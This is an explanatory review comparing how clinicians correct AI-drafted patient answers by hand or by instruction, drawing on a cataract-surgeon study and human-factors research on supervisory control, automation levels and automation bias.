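# Editing AI drafts directly or by instruction: reviewer effort, errors and the human-factors evidence on supervisory control

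## Two ways to correct an AI draft, and the idea of supervisory control

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can draft a letter or a reply to a patient in seconds, and a reviewer usually has to check the draft before it goes out. A reviewer who finds a mistake can either change the words by hand (direct editing) or tell the system what to change and have it rewrite the draft (indirect editing). Few researchers have compared the two methods on AI text, but engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying the related question of how well people catch faults when they oversee a machine doing a job they used to do themselves.

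The names of the two methods come from *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a study in which nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. One question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. The model's draft began "No, a needle is not put into your eye during cataract surgery", which is false. A surgeon working by hand replaced that sentence with one beginning "Yes, needles are used in a standard way". Another surgeon, working by instruction, typed "remove the first sentence" and left the rewriting to the system.

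The typed sentence gives the patient the right answer. The instruction, taken literally, only deletes the wrong one, so a patient who asked a yes-or-no question might have to work out the answer from the rest. The surgeon could just as easily have told the system to say that needles are used, so this problem isn't inherent to indirect editing. But an instruction lets a reviewer remove an error without stating the correct fact, which typing a replacement requires.

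Step by step, the two reviews go like this:

| Step | Direct editing | Indirect editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Go through the whole draft | Go through the whole draft |
| Notice | Realise that surgeons do use needles, so the first sentence is false | Realise the same thing |
| Decide | Work out the right sentence | Work out an instruction that will produce the right sentence |
| Change | Type the sentence | Send the instruction and wait for the system to rewrite the draft |
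| Recheck | Reread the new sentence and its neighbours | Check that the system followed the instruction and altered nothing else; if it went wrong, write another instruction and check again |

Reading the draft and noticing problems are the same in both columns. The workflows first differ at the third step, and they differ most at the last. A person who has just typed a sentence knows exactly which words are new, but a person who has just received a rewrite doesn't unless the software has a change display, a view that marks what the system added to and deleted from the previous version.

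If one workflow leads people to catch more of the errors already in the draft, the explanation must be indirect. People may read more closely when they expect to do the rewriting themselves, which would favor direct editing. Or the extra rereading in editing by instruction may give them a second chance to catch errors they missed, which would favor that workflow. Both explanations seem plausible.

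### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a US Army report on air defence, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco recount that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, arrived at the idea through a problem in space flight. Signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing the intelligence between the ground controllers and the onboard systems. In supervisory control generally, people handle the goals and higher-level tasks, and the machine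 directs the moment-to-moment operations.

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, defines supervisory control as intermittent interaction with a computer, in which the operator sends commands, gets feedback, and acts on the task only through the machine. Editing a draft by instruction can fit this definition almost literally. In the software that Sharma and colleagues built, a surgeon giving instructions could not type in the draft.

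Sheridan listed five functions that remain for the person in such systems. Both ways of editing involve them, to different extents.

- Planning is choosing what the system should achieve. For the needle question, the reviewer settles what the patient needs to know. Nothing here depends on the workflow.
- Teaching is giving the computer its instructions or changing its settings. The direct editor does little of this once the draft exists. For the indirect editor it is the main way of getting anything changed.
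- Monitoring is spreading one's attention so as to see whether the system is on track. A direct editor monitors the draft. An indirect editor monitors the draft and then every revision of it.
- Intervening is interrupting the machine when something has gone wrong, either to update its instructions or to take direct control.
- Learning is building up a mental model of how the system behaves, good enough to predict it in new situations. Both reviewers can learn what sort of mistake the drafts contain. The indirect editor also has to learn which instructions work.

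The two workflows differ in how the reviewer intervenes, which in Sheridan's definition can mean either updating the instructions, as in indirect editing, or taking control, as in direct editing. A direct editor therefore still supervises the drafting and works manually only on the correction. Hawley and colleagues treat manual and supervisory control as ends of a continuum, and argue that a good system should let operators return to manual work when a situation calls for it. A reviewer with a full-featured editing tool can do the same by typing one fix and requesting the next.

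Sheridan also arranged the functions in three nested loops. The inner loop is monitoring, where a hint of something odd leads the operator to look further. In the middle loop, intervention leads back to teaching, because an operator who has stepped in usually has to give the machine a new goal. In the outer loop, learning leads back to planning the next job. An indirect editor repeats the middle loop with each instruction and has to monitor the result each time. A direct editor mostly avoids that loop, because typing makes the correction.

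### Stages, levels and the degree of automation

Comparing how much of the work a machine does in different workflows requires a scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed the scheme that most later research builds on. They divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying out the action. Each stage can be at any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system.

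In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Christopher Wickens, one of the three, illustrates the scheme with aircraft collision warnings. A display that shows all nearby traffic automates the assessment of the situation at a low level, and one that shows only the most threatening aircraft automates more of it. An aid that suggests "climb or turn left" automates part of the next stage, the decision, and one that commands "climb, climb" automates nearly all of it.

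Researchers often describe levels of automation using a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time, and at level 10 it acts without the person's input. Adjacent levels can differ a great deal in practice. The Patriot missile system has one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the operator can only veto. Cummings and colleagues report that the veto mode gave operators about 15 seconds, too little time to tell friend from foe or rule out the false targets the radar was known to produce. An AI draft that goes out only after a person approves it is at level 5.

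*Degree of automation* combines the two dimensions. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

In the needle example, both workflows automate the drafting. The system selects what to tell the patient and writes it out, and a person approves the result. Correcting the draft is a second, smaller task with its own stages: finding the fault, choosing a remedy and putting the remedy into the text. In direct editing the reviewer does all three. In indirect editing the reviewer finds the fault and outlines the remedy, but the system chooses the actual words and puts them into the text. Indirect editing therefore has the higher degree of automation, and most of what human-factors research can contribute to the comparison depends on this difference.

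Wickens sums up the expected consequence with a lumberjack's rule: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation helps more when it works and does more harm when it fails, particularly the first time. In one experiment supporting the rule, people operated a simulated NASA robotic arm. They steered by hand, steered with an on-screen line that marked the path, or used an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly through hours of practice and six trials, but on the seventh the coordinates were wrong and the line ran into a table. Until then, people had performed better with more automation, but on the failed trial the autopilot led to the worst outcomes. The line alone gave people part of the benefit with little downside.

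For editing, the rule suggests the hypothesis that indirect editing should save more effort when the rewrites are good, but leave reviewers less able to cope when a rewrite goes wrong. The evidence so far doesn't establish that indirect editing leaves more errors. The two workflows share the drafting, which is most of the automation, so they probably differ less than a guide line and an autopilot do. The evidence on degree of automation is also less uniform than the rule suggests. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others in which people using the most automated aid coped better after it broke down, apparently because they had spent more time cross-checking it, although differences in time pressure and practice make that result harder to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning also agree with a critic of these models that they may not describe how operators behave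 in complex real systems.

### Why people who watch lose track

The usual explanation for the harder fall involves *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is going on in a task, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For the needle draft, perceiving means noticing that the first sentence says no needles are used, understanding means recognising that this is false, and anticipating might mean foreseeing a patient who goes into the operating theatre reassured and then sees a needle.

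People who have been watching automation are slower or worse at noticing a failure and taking over than people who have been doing the task themselves. This is the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which Endsley and Esin Kiris examined in a 1995 experiment. Wickens traces it to three breakdowns. The watcher may not notice that something is wrong, having stopped looking closely at a system that has always worked. Or the watcher may notice but not understand what is wrong, partly because people remember what they did better than what they watched (the generation effect). Over time, the watcher also loses the skill that the machine replaced. Wickens and co-workers pooled experiments that varied the degree of automation and found lower situation awareness at higher degrees. The effect was statistically significant but weak, and Wickens cautions that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

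The generation effect is perhaps the most likely of these to matter for a single short document. Reviewers who type a correction themselves remember the new sentence, whereas if they ask the AI for it, they have to read it as someone else's text.

Much of this reasoning goes back to a paper on process plants and flight decks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job. The two most important are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

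Bainbridge argued that taking over requires more than average skill, because something unusual has happened. But skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people don't use it often. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, which takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it.

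Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways worse, though it looks easier. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens in what they are watching. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more dimensions into account, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

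Some of these points apply to documents better than others. A draft doesn't change during review, so the reviewer can look things up and take as long as the deadline allows, unlike a plant operator facing a fast failure. The half-hour limit concerns watching for rare signals and isn't a measured limit on reading. The points about skill and about judging acceptability apply more directly. A surgeon knows about needles without looking anything up, but a reviewer who uses a model because it knows more about the subject is in the position that Bainbridge called impossible.

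Bainbridge's remarks on hidden failure may matter most. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, so Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Language models often fail without being obvious about it. The needle sentence is a *silent error*, an error with no outward sign such as garbled wording or a failed test. It is as grammatical and confidently worded as the true sentences around it.

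*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) still uses "irony" as Bainbridge did, to mean a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. An example would be an instructed rewrite that fixes the needle sentence but also changes the advice on eye drops without flagging the change.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency, one of two terms researchers use for over-reliance on machines, means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants. Wickens gives the example of a China Airlines flight that lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated by lowering a wing, and the crew did not monitor the engine's thrust. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and fell into a steep descent.

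Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion instead of seeking information or using one's own judgment. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people managed a simulated life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in the other acted on it, although they could have checked it against other readings.

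In document review, a complacent reviewer skims the fortieth draft because the previous thirty-nine were fine. A reviewer showing automation bias reads the sentence containing the error and doubts it, but leaves it in, assuming there was a reason for it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the two by type of failure, linking automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice.

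In practice, complacency and automation bias overlap. Most of the people who acted on the wrong diagnosis did so without looking at the evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that attention is central to both problems and that both occur in experts as well as novices. It also reports that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If that holds for editing, telling reviewers to be careful will do little in either workflow.

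### What to count

A figure for the "error rate" of a review method can refer to three different things.

A missed error is one already in the draft that the reviewer does not notice. The natural way to express it is as a share of the errors the draft contained, which requires somebody to know how many there were. An introduced error was not in the draft; the person or the system added it while correcting something else. Here the number of changes matters, since a reviewer who changes nothing introduces nothing. Then there are the errors left in the final text, which are what the patient actually gets:

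errors left = missed errors + errors noticed but not put right + introduced errors that nobody caught

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of drafts contains 20 errors. A direct editor notices and fixes 14 but introduces 1, leaving 6 original errors and 1 new one. An indirect editor notices 16 and gets them all fixed, but the rewrites add 5 new errors and the editor catches only 2 of those, leaving 4 original errors and 3 new ones. Both workflows end with 7 errors, but the direct editor needs help spotting errors while reading, and the indirect editor needs help rechecking the rewrites. A change display would help far more with rechecking than with reading.

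Effort should similarly be separated into time and workload. Workload is measured by asking people how demanding the task felt, often with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Checking a machine can add to the workload without replacing any of the work. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer was an extra job, and the system as a whole did worse with the computer than without it. Time and workload can also move in opposite directions. The cataract surgeons found giving instructions less demanding than editing by hand, but it took them longer.

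## Eye surgeons correcting AI drafts by hand and by instruction

The cataract study seems to be the only one so far that directly compares the two workflows on AI-written text. In June and July 2025, Sharma and colleagues worked with nine surgeons at the Jaipur and Hyderabad branches of Sankara Eye Hospital, all of whom did at least ten cataract operations a week. The surgeons answered 144 common patient questions taken from an earlier chatbot. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another corrected an AI draft by hand, and a third corrected an AI draft by instruction, which produced 432 answers in total. Every surgeon used each method on 16 questions, in random order. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote the drafts and carried out the instructions.

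After each instruction, the software showed additions in green and struck through deletions in red, and the surgeon could go back to earlier versions. Surgeons editing by hand had an ordinary text box with no change display. This difference probably made instruction look slightly better in the comparison, because the display made bad rewrites easy to see.

The surgeons then rated answers from colleagues in another group for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which method had produced each answer. According to the paper, each answer got two ratings, but its description of the procedure implies three (nine raters, 48 questions each, three answers per question).

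| | Writing from scratch | Direct editing | Editing by instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average length of final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers with a harmful rating | 14 | 7 | 5 |

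### Less demanding, but slower

On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the surgeons rated instruction the least demanding method, both mentally and physically, and writing from scratch the most demanding. The paper gives this ranking but not the scores, so it's hard to say how big the difference was.

Direct editing took 27.9 seconds per answer and instruction took 46.4, a statistically significant difference. Among drafts that the surgeons changed, the averages were 50.2 and 85.3 seconds. This difference is larger in seconds but was not statistically significant in the paper's analysis, which included far fewer answers.

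The averages also imply that surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged when they could edit by hand, and about 25 seconds when they could only give instructions. Almost all the extra time that instruction took therefore went into making changes. If people read more closely when they expect to do the rewriting themselves, surgeons who could edit by hand might be expected to spend longer on these unchanged drafts, and they didn't. Reading time is only a rough proxy for attention, though, and individual times varied so much that a four-second difference means little.

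The surgeons usually needed more than one instruction to change a draft. They gave 134 instructions on 51 answers, an average of 2.6 per answer, and two answers needed seven. One surgeon said that an AI answer tends to make several points, each of which needs its own fix. Others put several fixes in one instruction, such as a long one that told the system to delete three lines and supplied two new sentences word for word. Another surgeon said that when a long draft was wrong throughout, the only option was to type the whole answer into the instruction box. The reviewer is then writing the answer by hand anyway, and using the system only adds a delay and something more to check.

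Instruction felt easier partly because the system worked out where new text should go and how to phrase it. One surgeon disliked direct editing because it was hard to see where to put a new sentence, which also had to match the grammar of the AI's text. With instruction, surgeons still had to decide what to ask for and check whether the system had done it, which some found natural and others found uncertain. It seems plausible that people mind a minute of giving short commands less than half a minute of editing sentences.

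Reviews of AI drafts in hospitals have found a similar difference between how the work feels and how long it takes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Many clinicians in these studies felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

All of the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons accepted unchanged. Changing a draft by hand took 50.2 seconds, about the same as the 52.0 seconds it took to write an answer from scratch, and changing one by instruction took significantly longer. Timothy Burdick of Dartmouth Health says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. But a doctor who has to edit three quarters of a draft may spend longer than it would take to write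 the message. Burdick guesses that the share needing edits must fall below 30% for the benefit to be substantial.

Differences in length complicate the comparison with writing from scratch. The surgeons' own answers averaged 90 characters, while AI drafts they had edited by hand averaged 264. Raters scored both kinds of AI-assisted answer above the unaided ones for accuracy, completeness and safety. But the surgeons thought the AI drafts were too long for patients and spent much of their editing time cutting them.

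### Errors that the corrections introduced

The paper's abstract says that indirect editing "reduced effort but introduced errors", while direct editing ensured precision but involved a higher workload. Indirect editing did reduce workload, but it did not save time. The study has three kinds of evidence about errors, and not all of it favors direct editing.

Start with the instructions that went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found five cases in which the system didn't do exactly what the surgeon had asked, or 3.7% of the 134 instructions. They describe three:

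- A surgeon asked the system to remove the third sentence, and it removed the second.
- A surgeon asked it to remove everything from "eating" onwards, and it took out two additional sentences.
- A surgeon asked it to remove the second and fourth sentences, and it removed only the second. The surgeon had to ask again, this time for the third sentence, since the old fourth had moved up.

All three were deletions, and at least two depended on counting sentences. In the first two cases the system introduced an error by removing text that should have stayed. In the third it only left an existing problem in place. Reviewers could avoid most such problems by quoting the words to delete, or by selecting them if designers made that possible.

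Because the changes were highlighted, the surgeons generally caught these failures quickly and either reworded the instruction or went back a version. The paper reports no case of one of the five ending up in a submitted answer. The failures wasted time and perhaps reduced trust, but they aren't evidence that instruction made the answers worse for patients.

Direct editing also introduced errors. Nine hand-edited answers, from six of the surgeons, contained informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes, and the researchers found no such problems in the answers edited by instruction. If all nine were among the 34 drafts that surgeons changed, more than a quarter of the hand-corrected drafts had these problems. The nine flawed answers and the five failures in editing by instruction don't show that direct editing is more error-prone, because deleting the wrong sentence is more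 likely to mislead a patient about surgery than a misplaced comma is. But the nine answers still contained errors when finished, while most of the five failures occurred during editing.

The blinded ratings are the best evidence on the finished answers, and they slightly favored instruction. The difference in harm scores across all the answers was significant (p < .05). Accuracy also favored instruction, but not significantly (p = .07), and completeness hardly differed (p = .7). The counts of harmful ratings, seven for direct editing and five for instruction, are too close to show a difference, and the paper doesn't report what score made an answer count as harmful.

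That result is probably weak evidence. The surgeons changed 34 drafts by hand and 51 by instruction, so for at least 59 of the 144 questions they left the draft unchanged under both methods. Both methods used the same draft for the needle question. If they did so for every question, at least 59 pairs of answers were identical, and any difference in ratings within those pairs was noise. Any real difference between the methods must then have come from the other questions, of which there were at most 85.

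This result has several possible explanations. Surgeons using instructions changed more drafts, so they may have fixed more problems. They may also have cut less. Hand editors shortened the drafts they changed from 356 characters to 264 on average. If the untouched drafts were equally long under both methods, drafts changed by instruction ended up at around 340 characters, so they would have kept more of the original warnings and details. One surgeon complained that it was hard to condense an answer through instructions. Or the raters, who judged against their own practice without an answer key, may have preferred smoother prose.

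The ratings are hard to reconcile with the impression the abstract leaves. A fairer summary would be that, compared with editing by hand, instruction felt easier, took longer, occasionally went wrong in ways the surgeons could see, and produced answers that other surgeons rated at least as safe.

Instructing a model to correct a draft may not make the whole draft consistent. One surgeon said that direct editing might require correcting the same point again in the next sentence, whereas instruction removed such inconsistencies automatically. That may often be true in a reply of a few sentences. But *EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether language models carry a factual change through the rest of a scientific manuscript, found that even the strongest system missed roughly 30% of the hard cases, where other statements depend on the changed fact only implicitly. Damage can also build up when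 a system rewrites a longer document many times.

One cataract draft told patients to eat nothing for six hours before surgery, which is advice for a general anaesthetic. Cataract surgery typically needs only a local anaesthetic, and the correct advice was two hours, with a light breakfast allowed. If a later sentence in the draft told the patient to skip breakfast, a system that changed only the number would leave the answer contradicting itself. The reviewer would have to read the unchanged text to notice, and a display that highlights changes makes it tempting to skip that text.

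### Why the study has no detection rate

None of this shows which method has the better detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained. Sharma and colleagues didn't plant errors or count the ones the surgeons missed.

Surgeons changed 35.4% of drafts by instruction and 23.6% by hand, but these shares are a poor measure of errors corrected because most changes had little to do with errors. The researchers sorted the edits from both methods into 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions, 9 rewordings and 27 corrections of incorrect or ambiguous content, but didn't break down the corrections by method. Many edits adapted the text to India because the prompt that produced the drafts hadn't mentioned the country. For example, surgeons converted dollars to rupees and replaced the name of one surgical technique with that of another more common there.

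The difference between 51 and 34 could also be due entirely to two surgeons who preferred giving instructions, since each surgeon had only 16 drafts per method.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. One surgeon described a draft that told patients they could take a head bath (wash their hair) one week after surgery. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong". If one week is acceptable, there was no error to catch. If it is wrong, the surgeon noticed the error but deferred to the draft, which looks like automation bias.

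Surgeons don't always agree on whether an answer needs correcting. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes an earlier cataract chatbot that told a patient to wait 10 days before a head bath. One doctor marked the answer accurate and complete, and another changed it to two weeks. Both answers went into the chatbot's knowledge base. It then gave patients "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to suit their own preferences. The expert who maintained the knowledge base made "factual corrections" to 7.62% of answers, and most of those also reflected personal preference.

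*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this kind of disagreement by estimating how much a clinician would have to add to a draft and delete from it to reach the reply they would have written unaided. Using one clinician's reply as another's draft would save only 24% of the editing. The best AI drafts would save 25 to 26%, so by this measure they were about as useful as a colleague's reply.

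The cataract surgeons were free to edit the drafts but left 76% of them unchanged. The earlier figure implies that clinicians who insisted on their own version would rewrite most of any draft, whoever wrote it. The two figures measure different things in different settings, but the contrast suggests that reviewers accept a good deal of text they would never have written. Much of that is harmless, and it's where the time savings come from. But a log of edits looks the same whether a reviewer made a reasonable concession, deferred to a draft that was wrong or failed to notice the problem.

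A different design, in which the researchers know which drafts contain errors, can measure detection. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and co-workers, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to fix two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed them all, yet 90% of the group agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The two-thirds figure may include errors that doctors noticed but left in place. The experiment also had no group that edited by instruction, so it can't show how that method compares with editing by hand.

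To test whether reviewers catch more errors by editing directly or by instruction, researchers would need to give both groups the same drafts, with the same clear-cut planted errors and a display of changes, and then ask what each person had noticed. They would also need a much larger study than the cataract one. Suppose direct editors catch a third of the errors, as in Biro's experiment, and instruction raises or lowers that by ten percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 370 opportunities to catch an error under each method, and more because each person contributes several. The cataract study had 144 drafts per method, which would have been too few even if every draft had contained an error.

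### Nine surgeons, short answers and an older model

The study used a convenience sample of nine surgeons from one hospital group in urban India. A sample this small can reveal a good deal about how a workflow goes wrong, but its averages depend heavily on which surgeons took part. No patients rated the answers, so the study didn't test whether patients would have understood them or preferred the shorter ones.

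The surgeons were also new to correcting drafts by instruction. They had about an hour of training, with five practice questions per method, but had been typing corrections for most of their working lives. In the focus groups, they attributed some of their slowness with instructions to this inexperience. Practice would probably narrow the gap, especially if surgeons learned to combine several fixes in one instruction, but it may not close it, because the reviewer still has to check each rewrite.

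The researchers had asked everyone to use a laptop or desktop, but three surgeons did one of their two sessions on a phone, accounting for a sixth of all the answers. All three preferred instruction on the phone, where placing a cursor or holding down the delete key was a nuisance. Some of the workload advantage of instruction may therefore come from small screens. The phones presumably also slowed down direct editing, so its speed advantage on a full keyboard may be larger than the averages suggest. The phone sessions may be more realistic for some doctors, since one surgeon reported rarely sitting at a computer and being more likely to use a phone for such work.

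The drafts were about 60 words long, which is realistic for patient messages. Clinicians' replies averaged between 53 and 70 words in the datasets that Seegmiller and colleagues used. Results from such short drafts are weak evidence about a ten-page report, where one instruction could save time by replacing dozens of manual changes. But the system could also alter passages far from the one the reviewer had in mind, and the reviewer would have much more to recheck. Whether the time saved would outweigh these drawbacks probably depends on how many places need the correction.

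The surgeons also knew that no patient was waiting for these answers. In the live hospital pilots that the scoping review covers, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they did use before sending them. This difference may arise partly because real replies have to fit a particular patient's history, while the cataract questions were general. The high rate of unedited drafts and the resulting time savings may not carry over to real patient messages.

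GPT-4o was about a year old when the surgeons used it, and current models are much stronger. A newer model would presumably follow an instruction to delete the third sentence more reliably and need correcting less often. Both changes would make instruction faster, but they wouldn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to find, because reviewers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

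### Combining the two methods

Sharma and colleagues conclude that future tools should let reviewers switch freely between methods. Direct editing suited small corrections but was awkward for major rewrites. Instruction worked well for grammar and flow, but less well for deletions or large changes. They suggest AI grammar correction for text a doctor has written, a quick way to delete large sections or start afresh when editing by hand, and a clear undo button for instructions. They also suggest voice input on phones, which suits short instructions better than cursor work. They didn't test any of these combinations.

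No replication of the study seems to have appeared by December 2026. The most similar experiment is in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026), where 18 participants, two thirds of them data journalists, tried to reproduce computer-made maps from the *Washington Post*. Each person worked on one map with menus and sliders, one by giving written instructions to GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant, here running GPT-5), and one with a tool that allowed both methods.

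Everyone finished using the menus, in a median of 5 minutes 17 seconds, but only half finished using Copilot in the half hour allowed. Participants also reported a higher workload with Copilot, at 10.0 on a 20-point scale compared with 4.3 for the menus, which is the reverse of what the surgeons reported.

The reversal makes some sense, because the menus showed people what they could change, whereas a text box gives no such help to a surgeon editing by hand. Copilot could also undo earlier progress while following a new instruction. When one participant asked for a color scheme on a map with symbols scaled by size, Copilot added the colors but removed the scaling. However, Copilot and the menu-based tool were different products, so the comparison reflects more than the choice between acting and instructing. The experiment also measured whether people finished the map, not whether they noticed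 hidden errors.

With the combined tool, which offered both menus and instructions, people made only 6.14% of their edits by instruction. They gave 55 instructions, mostly to automate repetitive changes or to get help when they didn't know which control to use. The combined tool did not clearly improve speed or workload compared with the menus alone. If reviewers of text behave the same way, they would use a hybrid editor mostly for direct editing and only occasionally give instructions. But text boxes are clumsier than sliders, so reviewers might well use instructions more, particularly on phones.

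Another way to combine the methods is for the person to type the correction and the system to deal with its consequences. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, tried this on exam-style science problems. When a model made a mistake in its working, the user corrected the faulty step and the model redid the rest from there. They report that this improved the success rate of corrections by more than 25% compared with pointing out the mistake in a follow-up message. Their software also reworked the user's edit into a new prompt, so the improvement can't all be attributed to typing the correction. The method also helps only after someone has found the mistake.

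With this approach, the surgeon would have to correct the first sentence of the answer to the needle question by hand, then ask the system to do the tedious work of revising the rest to match.

To guard against automation bias, Sharma and colleagues suggest periodic audits or making doctors justify their edits. Audits seem sensible, but asking for justifications could easily backfire because it makes changing a draft more work than accepting it. It also would not have applied to the surgeon who left "1 week" unchanged.

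## Whether people who act notice failures sooner than people who watch

The case for direct editing relies on experiments with machines because there is no count of missed errors for each way of editing. If people who steer a system notice its faults sooner than people who watch an autopilot steer it, a reviewer who retypes sentences might notice faults in a draft sooner than one who sends instructions. Engineers and psychologists have compared steering with watching since the 1960s. Their results conflict, and the reasons help us judge how much of this research applies to editing.

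### A navigation aid that stopped working

Endsley and Kiris, in their 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, used a simulated car-navigation task. People chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. The experiment compared five levels of control:

- The person decided alone.
- The system made recommendations and the person decided.
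- The system chose, and acted if the person agreed.
- The system chose and acted unless the person objected.
- The system did everything.

Then the system failed and people had to decide without it. Those who had been relying on full automation took slightly longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves all along. Endsley and Kiris also questioned participants about the situation they were in. People working with the automation knew the basic facts about as well as people deciding alone, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. This loss of understanding was smaller among people who kept some part in the decisions.

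In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley lists three ways automation can reduce awareness: people monitor less carefully, they get different feedback, or they switch from active to passive processing. The participants still noticed basic facts, which they should have missed if they had simply stopped paying attention. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the switch to passive processing was the most likely explanation. People choosing a route have to weigh the alternatives, and they come to understand the situation by doing so. They can skip that step when they are given a finished route.

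For editing, this suggests that a reviewer could read every word of a rewrite the AI made on instruction and still have only a shallow idea of whether it is coherent. But Endsley and Kiris measured how long people took to decide after a failure, not how many wrong recommendations they spotted. The closest equivalent in the cataract study would be the time a surgeon needs to write an answer after the AI breaks down, and a patient waiting for a reply would hardly notice a few extra seconds.

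### Ten ways to divide a task

Endsley and David Kaber then tried a finer scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They produced ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

Kaber and Endsley describe the experiment in more detail in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty students played a computer game in which colored boxes moved towards the center of a display at different speeds. Players earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the center. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so players needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation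 failed three times, leaving the player in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two, the game froze three times while the player answered questions about what was going on.

Five of the ten levels show most of what happened:

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes overlooked |
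| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | More boxes dealt with than by hand, but poor recovery from failures |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Fewer boxes dealt with than when the person planned alone |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Very few boxes overlooked and better understanding, but poor recovery from failures |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding than under manual control |

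Batch processing is the closest match to correcting a draft by instruction, since the person decides what to do and the machine does it. While the automation worked, players benefited most from this kind of help. After a failure, they took longer to regain control if they had been lining up targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these players were concentrating on future targets and ignored what was happening in front of them. A reviewer who puts five fixes into one instruction is also queuing up work. If the same thing happens with text, the reviewer would save time but find it harder to notice that one of the fixes went wrong.

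When the person and the computer both generated options, performance was significantly worse than when either generated them alone. This gives some reason to doubt that a person and a model will draft better together. Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating strategies may have overloaded the players. Considering someone else's options as well as your own is extra work, and similar work may explain why the cataract surgeons took about as long to change a draft by hand as to write an answer from scratch.

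However, "performance" here means the number of boxes players dealt with. Players overlooked the fewest boxes at two levels, one where the computer generated the options and one where the player and the computer both did. Overlooking a box is more like missing an error than working slowly is, so joint drafting could be less efficient without being less safe. The analogy is loose, though, because the computer was also eliminating boxes.

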